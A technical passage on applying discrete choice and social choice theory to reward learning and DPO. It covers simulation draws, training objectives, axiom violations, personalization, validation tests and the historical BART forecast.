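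Estimates can change with the number of draws, so the developer should refit with a new random seed and with two or four times as many draws. The estimates should change little compared with their standard errors. If the estimated spread of tastes keeps growing as draws are added, the original number was too small. Too few draws can also make the likelihood of an unidentified model appear to have a clear maximum, so a result that looks stable at 50 draws may no longer be stable at 1,000.

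**Variances that collapse to zero.** An estimated variance can collapse to zero because annotators have the same tastes, but too few draws, unlinked pairs, or a bad starting value can also cause it. With normally distributed tastes, the gradient with respect to the standard deviation is zero when the standard deviation is zero, so a model that starts there, or falls there early in training, may never recover. The variance of the Gamma version of MixDPO also fell during training. Bias from using 16 draws can't be the reason, because that version uses a series instead of random draws.

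To find the cause, a developer can simulate annotators with a known spread of tastes on the same prompts, with the same number of choices each, and run the same training code. If the estimated spread still collapses, the problem is in the data design or the estimation. The analyst can ignore the sign of a negative standard deviation because, as Helveston explains, $\mu+\sigma z$ and $\mu-\sigma z$ have the same distribution.

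### What it costs

Draws add very little computation if the varying tastes enter after the network has processed the response. A network with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. With five varying tastes, 1,000 draws add tens of thousands of operations per comparison, so there is little reason to stop at 16 draws. If the draws changed the network's own weights, though, each one would need a separate forward pass, and 16 draws would take roughly 16 times as much computation as one.

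If tastes vary both between annotators and from one choice to the next, simulated likelihood requires a separate set of choice-level draws for every annotator-level draw. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) describes this as a substantial burden. With 100 draws at each level, every choice needs 10,000 evaluations.

A set of three requires three forward passes instead of two, so each record takes about 50% more computation. In the earlier plan, where 4 of each annotator's 20 tasks were best-of-three choices, total computation would rise by only 10%.

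Panel data mainly increase memory use. Computing the exact likelihood requires all of an annotator's choices in the same update, and 20 comparisons involve 40 responses. Splitting them across batches and applying the simulated likelihood to each part amounts to modeling one annotator as several people. One solution is to score all the responses without storing intermediate results, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, and then run each response through the network again to compute the update. A backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass increases training compute by about a third.

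The published runtimes below come from models that don't contain a large language model, so they indicate only how long it takes to fit the choice model. The studies used different hardware.

| Model and data | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probit, 2,873 choices from 3 options | GHK (Lee and colleagues) | 34 seconds |
| Same | Unbiased gradients (Lee and colleagues) | 6 seconds |
| Probit, 13,705 choices from 5 options | GHK (Lee and colleagues) | 7 minutes |
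| Same | Unbiased gradients (Lee and colleagues) | 3.5 minutes |
| Probit, 1 million choices from 20 options | Variational (Kim and colleagues) | 28 minutes |
| Factor model, 20 shoppers, 800 categories | Posterior sampling (Schmidt) | 2.2 hours |
| Same | Variational (Schmidt) | 1.7 minutes |
| Mixed logit, 4 varying tastes | Simulated likelihood, 50 draws (Helveston) | 3 seconds |
| Same | Simulated likelihood, 1,000 draws (Helveston) | 39 seconds |

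## Turning a richer choice model into a training objective

A fitted choice model predicts what annotators will choose, but to train a policy, the developer must also decide what the policy should maximise. This decision is easy to overlook with Bradley–Terry, which assigns each response a single reward. When annotators differ, each response has a distribution of utilities, and different summaries of that distribution can favour different responses.

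### What to maximise

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader who want a summary of a text. In the last column, each type is assumed to choose according to a Bradley–Terry model.

| Summary | Utility for type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Lowest utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
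| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 49.8% |

A developer who wants the highest average utility should train the model to write short or long summaries. One who wants the highest win rate, or the best result for the worst-off type, should train it to write medium ones. If the model were given each reader's type, it could write a long summary for type 1, a short one for type 2 and a medium one for type 3, and average utility would rise to 3.

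*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) justifies adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

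Helping the worst-off type requires knowing the level of each type's utility, which choices don't reveal. Adding 5 to every utility of types 1 and 3 wouldn't change their choices, but type 2 would then always be the worst off, and the rule would pick the short summary instead of the medium one. Ranking the responses by average utility across types would still give the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. A developer could still protect the worst-off type by measuring gains from a baseline, such as the reference policy, but this assumes that all types are equally well off at the baseline.

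Averaging people's rewards gives more weight to those who choose more consistently. Each person's rewards are measured in units of their own noise, so someone who chooses twice as consistently counts twice as much. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range would fix this, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care. We can't tell from choices alone whether to rescale. Win rates avoid the problem by counting each comparison as one vote, but they ignore how strongly people feel and depend on which rival responses are in the data.

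### Direct preference optimization with another link function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimal policy that Zeng and colleagues derive. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability ratio of the preferred response minus that of the other one. The reward gap is then $\beta\Delta$. If the better response wins with probability $F(\text{reward gap})$, the loss for one comparison is

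$$-\log F(\beta\Delta).$$

Setting $F=\sigma$ gives ordinary DPO, and $F=\Phi$ gives a probit version. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of $F$, so it works for any known link function.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds a noise scale $s$, so that the win probability is $F(\text{reward gap}/s)$. The loss then depends only on $\beta/s$, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. A ratio of 0.1 could come from a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. If noise varies between prompts, as in the model of Khorasani and colleagues, using the same ratio for every prompt moves the policy too little on the noisier ones.

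A developer who switches links should therefore adjust this setting too. At a setting of 0.1, predicting a 95% win rate requires a $\Delta$ of 29 with the logistic curve but only 16 with $\Phi$. Dividing $\Delta$ by 1.7 inside $\Phi$ makes the two curves comparable. According to the same paper, the setting also multiplies the gradient, so raising it makes each update larger as well as changing the target. Dividing the loss by the setting removes this effect on update size without changing the best policy.

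The substitution also works for larger choice sets if the choice probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Nested logit meets this condition, so a developer who knows the nests could replace each $V_i$ in its formula with $\beta$ times the response's log-probability ratio and train directly on best-of-three choices.

### Where the derivation breaks

Now suppose the reward gap is $g_u$ for annotators of type $u$. For the policy that maximises average utility, $\beta\Delta$ equals the average of $g_u$. But the win rate in the data is the average of $\sigma(g_u)$, which generally differs from $\sigma$ of the average $g_u$.

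In the summary example, the long summary's utility gaps over the medium one are 3, −1 and −1, which average 1/3. Ordinary DPO would learn this average only if the long summary won 58% of the time. The long summary wins 49.7% of the time, so DPO learns a slight preference for the medium one. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that writes each length equally often, the best policy for average utility would write the medium summary 2% of the time, but DPO's policy writes it 36% of the time.

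No other link function would fix this. If all three types preferred one response by 1/3, the average gap would be the same, but the win rate would be 58% instead of 49.7%. A function of the average gap can't give both win rates. For the same reason, neither the link that Kallus estimates from the data nor the one that Imai and colleagues learn in MixDPO would fix the problem.

Shirali and colleagues find an exact solution for data in which one annotator of every type labels every pair. They keep only the unanimous comparisons. Since $\sigma(g)/\sigma(-g)=e^g$, the probability that a unanimous group prefers the first response is

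$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)+\prod_u\sigma(-g_u)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_u g_u\Big).$$

The sum is the average gap times the number of types, so DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by the number of types learns the right policy.

The drawback is that this discards a lot of data. In the earlier population, where 60% of annotators prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, five annotators in those proportions would agree on only about one comparison in 9,400. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three annotator types, this waste is unavoidable for any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Such a loss can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every comparison on which annotators disagree.

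They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the share of test pairs on which the policy agreed with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. For a separate reward model, the share rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded. As a more practical method when the data allow it, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the pairs with that average and running ordinary DPO.

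### What ordinary training maximises

With unlimited data, DPO produces the same Borda ranking as a Bradley–Terry reward model, so its ranking also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, where three responses have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for the first type and 3, 9 and 4 for the second. The second response has the highest average utility. DPO ranks it first if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled rivals, but puts the first response on top if that share is 4%.

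They also estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as a rival could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 136 questions. The exact counts depend on the logit model used to estimate the utilities from each group's answers.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility training can lose. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same noise. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. Let $b$ be the largest possible utility gap in units of noise. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

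$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

even with unlimited users. Without a KL limit, ordinary reward learning guarantees at most the square of this number.

| Largest gap, $b$ | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for ordinary reward learning, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for ordinary reward learning may be better than the values in the last column, but for large $b$ it is at least about $b$, which is twice the best possible value.

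A population with $b=10$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 4.8% of users give one response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 95.2% give that response 0 and every other response 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, because the few strong preferences balance the many weak ones. The first response has five times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the comparison data.

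A KL limit can make ordinary training far worse. Again with $b=10$, suppose 4,999 of 5,000 users assign utilities of 0.1 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C, while the remaining user assigns 1 to B and 0 to the others. A's average utility is about 500 times B's. Both almost always lose to C, but B beats it 0.025% of the time and A only 0.022%, because one user strongly prefers B. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, training gives B a higher reward than A. This does no harm while the policy can write C. But if the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves the policy to choose between A and B, and training makes it favor B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with $b$ in such cases.

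This example requires compared responses that are very different from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the reference policy generates the compared responses, so developers who sample pairs that way may avoid the exponential loss.

Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks the policy with the best worst-case win rate, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without a KL limit. But a good guarantee for the worst population doesn't ensure a good result for every population. In the summary example, the Nash policy would always write the medium summary, which narrowly beats both of the others, and average utility would be 1 instead of 1.33.

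### Unanimous and majority preferences

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge reward learning by two requirements from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must do so. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry fails both requirements, as does every other method that minimises a convex loss of the usual kind, including probit.

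Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and warmth equally, and the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Response A scores 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, B scores 1 on both, and C scores 0 on both. The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A. If annotators always follow these rankings, every pair splits 60–40, so the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B's reward halfway between A's and C's. A differs from B by one unit of detail, while B differs from C by one unit of detail and one of warmth. These reward gaps are equal only if warmth has zero weight.

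Everyone would prefer a copy of C with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth to C itself, but the reward model would give the copy a lower score. Ge and colleagues complete the proof by adding near-copies of all three responses to the data, which hardly changes the fitted weights.

Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality if each response can have any reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can still violate Pareto optimality even when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a large reward model would fail.

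Better data can make linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this, under suitable assumptions, for comparisons whose feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, majority consistency can fail. Because many annotators rarely agree unanimously, Hollender and Kraiczy also apply Pareto optimality to a few written principles instead of to the annotators. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should get a higher reward.

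Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce both requirements by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward and keeping the total correction small. New responses have no correction, so the developer can deploy only the linear part. On a dataset of human deliberation, it violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

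*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary practice is better than these results suggest. If exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%. Ranking responses by average win rate is then the same as ranking them by how many rivals each one beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The paper proves that, in this setting, a reward model that can assign any reward to each response satisfies majority consistency, though it can still fail Pareto optimality.

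But the "majority" in this theorem is a single annotator, so the theorem shows only that the reward model agrees with the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a single label will be for B 40% of the time.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with one majority label. If every annotator gives a complete ranking, this satisfies both requirements, but it also treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. In the summary example, it would turn both of the medium summary's 50.3% win rates into 100%, and without a penalty on large rewards, that summary's reward would grow without limit. Majority consistency requires following the majority however weak its preference is, so a developer who wants high average utility has reason to reject it.

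### Offering several drafts

Economists value a set of options by its expected maximum utility, the utility a person can expect from choosing their favourite. Apart from an additive constant, this is $\ln G$ in the generalized extreme value models described earlier and $\ln\sum_i e^{V_i}$ in the logit model. A single response with a reward of 0 has a value of $\ln 1=0$. Adding a distinct response with the same reward raises the value to $\ln 2=0.69$, but adding a near-copy in the same nest, with $\lambda=0.3$, raises it to only $0.3\ln 2=0.21$. A distinct response with a reward of only −1.46 would add as much as the near-copy.

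This measure suits a product that shows several drafts and lets the user pick, and the earlier sushi experiment used it to choose the probit model's menus. In the summary example, offering the short and long versions together would give readers an average of 2.67, compared with 1.33 for either one alone. The measure doesn't suit a model that sends a single answer, because the user gets the utility of that answer, not the maximum. Alternating at random between two distinct responses that each have a reward of 0 gives the same average utility as always sending one of them.

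The formula also assumes that the noise represents real differences in taste. If the noise comes from careless reading, users who choose between two drafts sometimes pick the one they will like less, and the formula counts their mistakes as benefits. The formula leaves out the time it takes to read another draft, too.

Training a policy to give a single answer can make extra drafts useless. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, Nash learning always writes A, so ten drafts are ten copies of A. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, train a policy whose drafts stay varied. In their game, each of $k+1$ identical players writes one response, and the user's favourite wins. At equilibrium each player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and no player can do better by changing policy. For any rival policy, a user who sees $k$ drafts from the equilibrium policy will therefore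 like at least one of them as much as the rival's single answer with probability at least $k/(k+1)$. That is 67% for two drafts and 80% for four, and no method can guarantee more for every population.

### Adapting to each user

With a latent class model, the developer can average the classes' rewards for user $n$, weighting them by the class probabilities $h_{nc}$ from that user's past choices:

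$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_c h_{nc}\,r_c(x,y)\Big).$$

In the earlier example, half of annotators preferred long answers by 2 and half preferred short ones by 2, so the average gap for a new user is zero. The average gap becomes 1.52 in favour of long answers after the user picks the long answer in two of three comparisons, or 1.99 after they pick it in all three. If the developer has already trained one policy per class with the same reference policy and penalty, $\pi_n$ is proportional to the product of the class policies, each raised to the power $h_{nc}$.

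This only works for tastes that carry over from one prompt to another. If the model then shows only long answers, the user's choices will give no new information about length, so the model should occasionally offer a short one. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

A developer with little data on each user can adapt a policy to groups of users instead. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use one comparison per user to train a single policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to, and the groups can overlap. With enough data, the policy achieves the best possible distortion guarantee within every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the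 policy to produce it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. Adapting to groups that don't predict tastes doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee. A group with 1% of users requires about ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst distortion in any group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

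### Training on ranked choices

*Beyond Pairwise* extends DPO to data where an annotator picks the best response from a set or ranks the top few. Its logit version replaces the rewards in the softmax with $\beta$ times the log-probability ratios. For rankings, it uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices.

The paper also tests Mallows-RMJ, a model based only on the order of the responses. Each response is $\phi$ times as likely to win as the one ranked just above it, where $\phi$ is a constant below 1. With $\phi=0.5$, the better of two responses wins 67% of the time, whether it is slightly or much better. This model violates IIA, because adding a response ranked between two others changes their odds from 2:1 to 4:1. But it doesn't account for similarity, so it wouldn't treat near-copies correctly either. Its training loss adds a smoothed penalty for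 each rival that the policy scores above the annotator's choice. Each penalty has an upper limit, so a single mislabelled comparison does less damage than in DPO.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama 3 8B using prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The length-controlled column corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

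| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, top-two rankings split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Logit, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Logit, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The best method beat DPO by 12.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.7 points after correcting for length, so much of the improvement probably came from longer answers. With Gemma 2 9B, DPO had the higher length-controlled score, 58.0% against 55.6%. With Mistral 7B, Mallows-RMJ did better, at 29.6% against 23.3%.

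Mallows-RMJ did well even on pairs, so the larger choice sets explain only part of its advantage over DPO. Ranking more than the top two responses did not consistently improve results. Splitting rankings into pairs gave worse results than ordinary DPO on every measure, which is another reason to train on the original choices. All the feedback came from a single reward model, so these experiments don't show how the methods handle disagreement between people.

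## Testing the fitted model on new choices

Developers usually test a reward model by holding out some comparisons and counting how often the model gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. This accuracy test barely distinguishes between the models in the earlier sections. To choose between them, a developer needs to use better measures than accuracy and test the models' predictions on new kinds of choices.

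### The limits of accuracy on held-out pairs

A model's accuracy on pairs depends only on which response it assigns the higher reward, so a logit and a probit model that rank the responses the same way are equally accurate. Suppose the better response in every pair wins 60% of the time. A model that gives the better response a 55% chance of winning and one that gives it a 95% chance are both right 60% of the time.

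The two models differ in average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. The first model scores −0.68 and the second −1.23, while a model that correctly predicts a probability of 60% scores −0.67.

Small differences in average log-likelihood add up over many choices. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logit model and a neural network to travel choices in London. On held-out trips, the logit was 74.0% accurate and the network 74.6%, with average log-likelihoods of −0.681 and −0.659. Over 10,000 trips, that gap of 0.022 per trip makes the observed choices $e^{220}$ times as likely under the network.

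If two models predict the same win rate for every pair, their likelihoods on anonymous pairwise comparisons will be equal, however many comparisons are collected. The earlier independent and correlated models of the joke responses agreed on every pair, but the independent model predicted that A would win 49% of best-of-three choices and the correlated model predicted 35%. If the correlated model is right, about 200 best-of-three choices would put its average log-likelihood two standard errors above the independent model's.

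### Calibration and likelihood-ratio tests

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual win rates, tests the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect accuracy. It isn't enough by itself, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the developer randomises which response comes first. Checking overall shares on the training data doesn't help either, because a logit model with a constant for each option always reproduces those shares exactly when fitted by maximum likelihood.

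If one model is a special case of another, the analyst can fit both to the same choices and compute

$$T = 2\,(\log L_{\text{richer}}-\log L_{\text{simpler}}).$$

When the simpler model is true, $T$ usually follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With one extra parameter, the analyst rejects the simpler model at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 3.84.

This cut-off is wrong for testing whether a taste varies between annotators. A mixed logit with one varying taste becomes an ordinary logit when the variance is zero, and a variance can't be negative. If annotators have the same taste, the estimated variance and $T$ are both zero in about half of all large datasets. In the other half, $T$ follows the usual distribution. The correct cut-off is therefore 2.71, and the p-value is half the usual one. With $T=3.0$, the p-value is 4.2% instead of 8.3%. An analyst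 who ignores the correction will too often conclude that annotators have the same taste.

The correction depends on the model:

- With two varying tastes whose estimates are uncorrelated, the cut-off is 4.23 instead of 5.99. Correlated estimates change it, and the analyst can find the right value by simulation.
- In a nested logit with one nest, the cut-off is 2.71 if the software keeps $\lambda$ at or below 1, and 3.84 if it allows higher values.
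- For a second latent class, neither formula works, because a class with no members could have any tastes. The analyst can instead simulate many datasets from the one-class model, fit both models to each, and count how often $T$ is as large as in the real data.

These tests assume that the model has few parameters relative to the number of choices, which isn't true of a large neural network. A developer could freeze the network and use a separate group of annotators to estimate only the scale, the nests or the variation in tastes. The logit and the richer model should both have a free scale parameter, or the richer one may fit better only because it corrects an overconfident network. The developer should also use enough random draws, since using too few lowers the mixed logit's simulated log-likelihood.

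The developer can compare models that aren't special cases of each other, such as nested and mixed logit, by their log-likelihoods on held-out choices. The standard error of the difference should treat each annotator as one observation. If each annotator makes 20 choices, and the log-likelihood differences for any two choices by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.2, treating the choices as independent would make the standard error less than half its true size.

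### Harder tests

**New annotators.** If the developer splits comparisons at random, most annotators appear in both the training and the test data. Holding out all of some annotators' choices tests whether the mixing distribution describes people outside the training data. The developer should score the joint probability of each person's choices. In the earlier example with long and short answers, the ordinary and mixed logit models both predict 50% for any single comparison. When two comparisons are scored together, the mixed logit's log-likelihood is 0.18 higher per annotator than the ordinary logit's, because it predicts that people will usually choose the same length twice. A separate test could measure how well the model adapts to a user by giving it a new annotator's first few choices and scoring its predictions of the rest.

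**New prompts.** A random split can also put the same prompt, or even the same response, in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole prompts often reveals overconfidence. If responses with a predicted win rate of 95% win only 80% of the time on new prompts, the reward gaps are about twice as large as they should be. If all the gaps are too large by a similar factor, the developer can halve the rewards. This test matters most for models that learn a noise scale for each prompt, because each scale may be based on very few comparisons.

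A developer who has fitted a model to pairs and triples can test it on sets of five. To test how the model handles near-copies, the developer can randomly assign annotators to choose from {A, C} or from {A, B, C}, where B is a paraphrase of A. If all three are equally good, logit predicts that C's share will fall from 50% to 33% when B is added, while a nested logit with $\lambda=0.3$ predicts a fall to 45%. About 75 three-way choices would separate these predictions by two standard errors. Separating $\lambda=0.3$ from $\lambda=0.5$ by the same margin would take about 850 choices. The developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from other prompts to avoid fitting the model to the test.

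**Responses from the trained policy.** Training selects responses with high rewards, including some whose rewards are too high. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If the developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, its reward will be about 3.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above. Random pairs from the reference policy contain few such responses, so they can't be used to measure this gap. The developer should ask annotators to compare the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's, and check whether the win rates match the reward model's predictions.

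### The BART forecast

The best-known test of a random utility model on new choices is McFadden's forecast of demand for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. The test was hard because nobody in the data had used this kind of transport.

McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of trips to work. His team's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Melvin Webber reports in ACCESS Magazine that total ridership was also far below the official forecast, with 131,400 riders in 1975 instead of the expected 258,500.

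The detailed results are much less impressive. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes a logit model fitted to 771 workers before BART opened and tested on a sample taken afterwards. The model greatly overestimated how many people would walk to a BART station. Train then removed that option and the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares.

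| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, walking to BART removed | Actual, walking to BART removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car to the station | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

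The last two columns match the figures in McFadden's article for every way of travelling. The famous 6.3% therefore seems to come from the second calculation, which, after the results were known, left out the option the model had predicted worst. With that option included, the model predicted 12.3%, closer to the official 15% than to the actual figure. McFadden writes that his team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

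Train considered three explanations. The first was a failure of IIA, as in the red bus/blue bus problem. The original model overestimated the total share of public transport by 37%. Train tried two models in which people first chose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport. One, which resembles a nested logit, reduced the error to 22%, and the other only to 35%. Train concluded that the failure of IIA was not the main cause, though the drop to 22% suggests that it contributed.

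The second explanation was that BART had unpleasant features the model didn't measure. For the forecast, Train had assumed that the unmeasured features of walking to BART were as good or bad as those of walking to a bus. When he refitted the model with data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. He found no significant difference in how people valued time spent walking, waiting or riding.

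The third was bad data. The software had calculated the later walking times to bus stops from a planned 1980 network with many more bus lines, so they were too short. Average walking times before the opening were 1.78 times as long, although the bus network had hardly changed.

A total could mislead a developer in the same way. A reward model might correctly predict that a new policy will win 60% of comparisons overall, but overestimate its win rate on coding and underestimate it on creative writing. If users later ask for more coding help, the overall prediction will be wrong too.

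The official forecast was also easy to beat. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell, which found that, on average, planners had greatly overestimated ridership for the ten federally funded US rail projects then operating.

### Later comparisons

Later studies have compared models on many more choices. The table shows the percentage of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

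| Choices predicted | Logit | Nested or mixed logit | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel behaviour, average over three surveys | 54.5% | 55.0% nested, 52.6% mixed | 57.8% |
| Travel in London | 74.0% | – | 74.6% |
| Hospitals, after another hospital closed | 40% | – | 46% |
| Boston schools, pairs, before a reform | 82% | 82% mixed | – |

The first row comes from *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021), which tested 105 models. The mixed logit's low score is misleading, because Wang and colleagues used it only on samples of 1,000 choices and let only the constants vary between people. Fitting it to 10,000 choices took more than ten hours. On the London survey, it was still slightly more accurate than logit, at 69.8% against 69.2%. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the richer models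 predicted probabilities better.

The hospital study is more relevant to reward learning because the options changed. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, studied six hospitals that closed after an earthquake, a storm or a tornado. They fitted models to earlier admissions and predicted where patients went after the closures. Always predicting the most popular hospital was right 29% of the time.

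Accuracy on a random 20% of the earlier admissions predicted well which models would do best on average after the closures, so ordinary held-out data can be useful even when the options change. But the machine-learning models' advantage over logit shrank among patients who were likely to have used the closed hospital. In Americus, Georgia, where the closed hospital had treated half of the area's patients, every machine-learning model did worse than logit among patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of going there. When Raval and colleagues combined the models' predictions, the best weight for logit also rose as the disruption increased.

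In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (2021), the same three economists studied where the closed hospitals' patients went. All eight of their standard logit models underestimated the largest flows to other hospitals. For every 10 percentage point increase in a flow, the gap between the actual and predicted share widened by about 4 points. Letting the dislike of travel vary between patients improved the models' performance by 20% to 25%. This is the clearest evidence here for a richer model, and it appeared only when an option was removed.

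Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, published forecasts before Boston changed which schools each family could apply to. For a typical family with a child entering the earlier of two kindergarten grades, the reform removed 16 options, added 3 and kept 9. Logit and mixed logit performed almost equally well both before and after the reform. Pathak and Shi suggest that their data on families and schools, including exact walking distances, left little variation for the mixed logit's random tastes to explain.

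Most of the error in Pathak and Shi's forecasts came from predicting who would apply. In one grade, a simple rule that ranked schools by test performance and then by distance did about as well as the choice models. With the actual applicants, the choice models consistently did better, and refitting them to the new choices hardly helped. A developer who forecasts how a policy will perform after release has a similar problem, because the forecast also depends on which prompts users send.

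Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated people choosing between two options by five different rules, some of which weren't based on utility. Here too, more flexible models generally predicted the choices better than logistic regression. Reward models already have this flexibility because a neural network computes the systematic utility. The remaining question for a developer is whether a richer noise model also helps.

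### Omitted attributes

A better network or noise distribution cannot fix a reward model whose weight on one attribute reflects the effect of another. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and each extra 100 words in the training data goes with an extra 0.5 units of accuracy. If the model's inputs include length but not accuracy, it will learn a weight of roughly 0.5 per 100 words. It will then predict that a response with 300 words of padding beats the unpadded version 82% of the time, when annotators would be indifferent.

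Economists have the same problem with prices. Better products tend to cost more, and the data rarely include everything that makes them better. If buyers' true weight on price is −1 but unmeasured quality rises by 0.8 with each extra dollar, the estimate will be about −0.2. A shop that relied on this estimate would set its prices too high.

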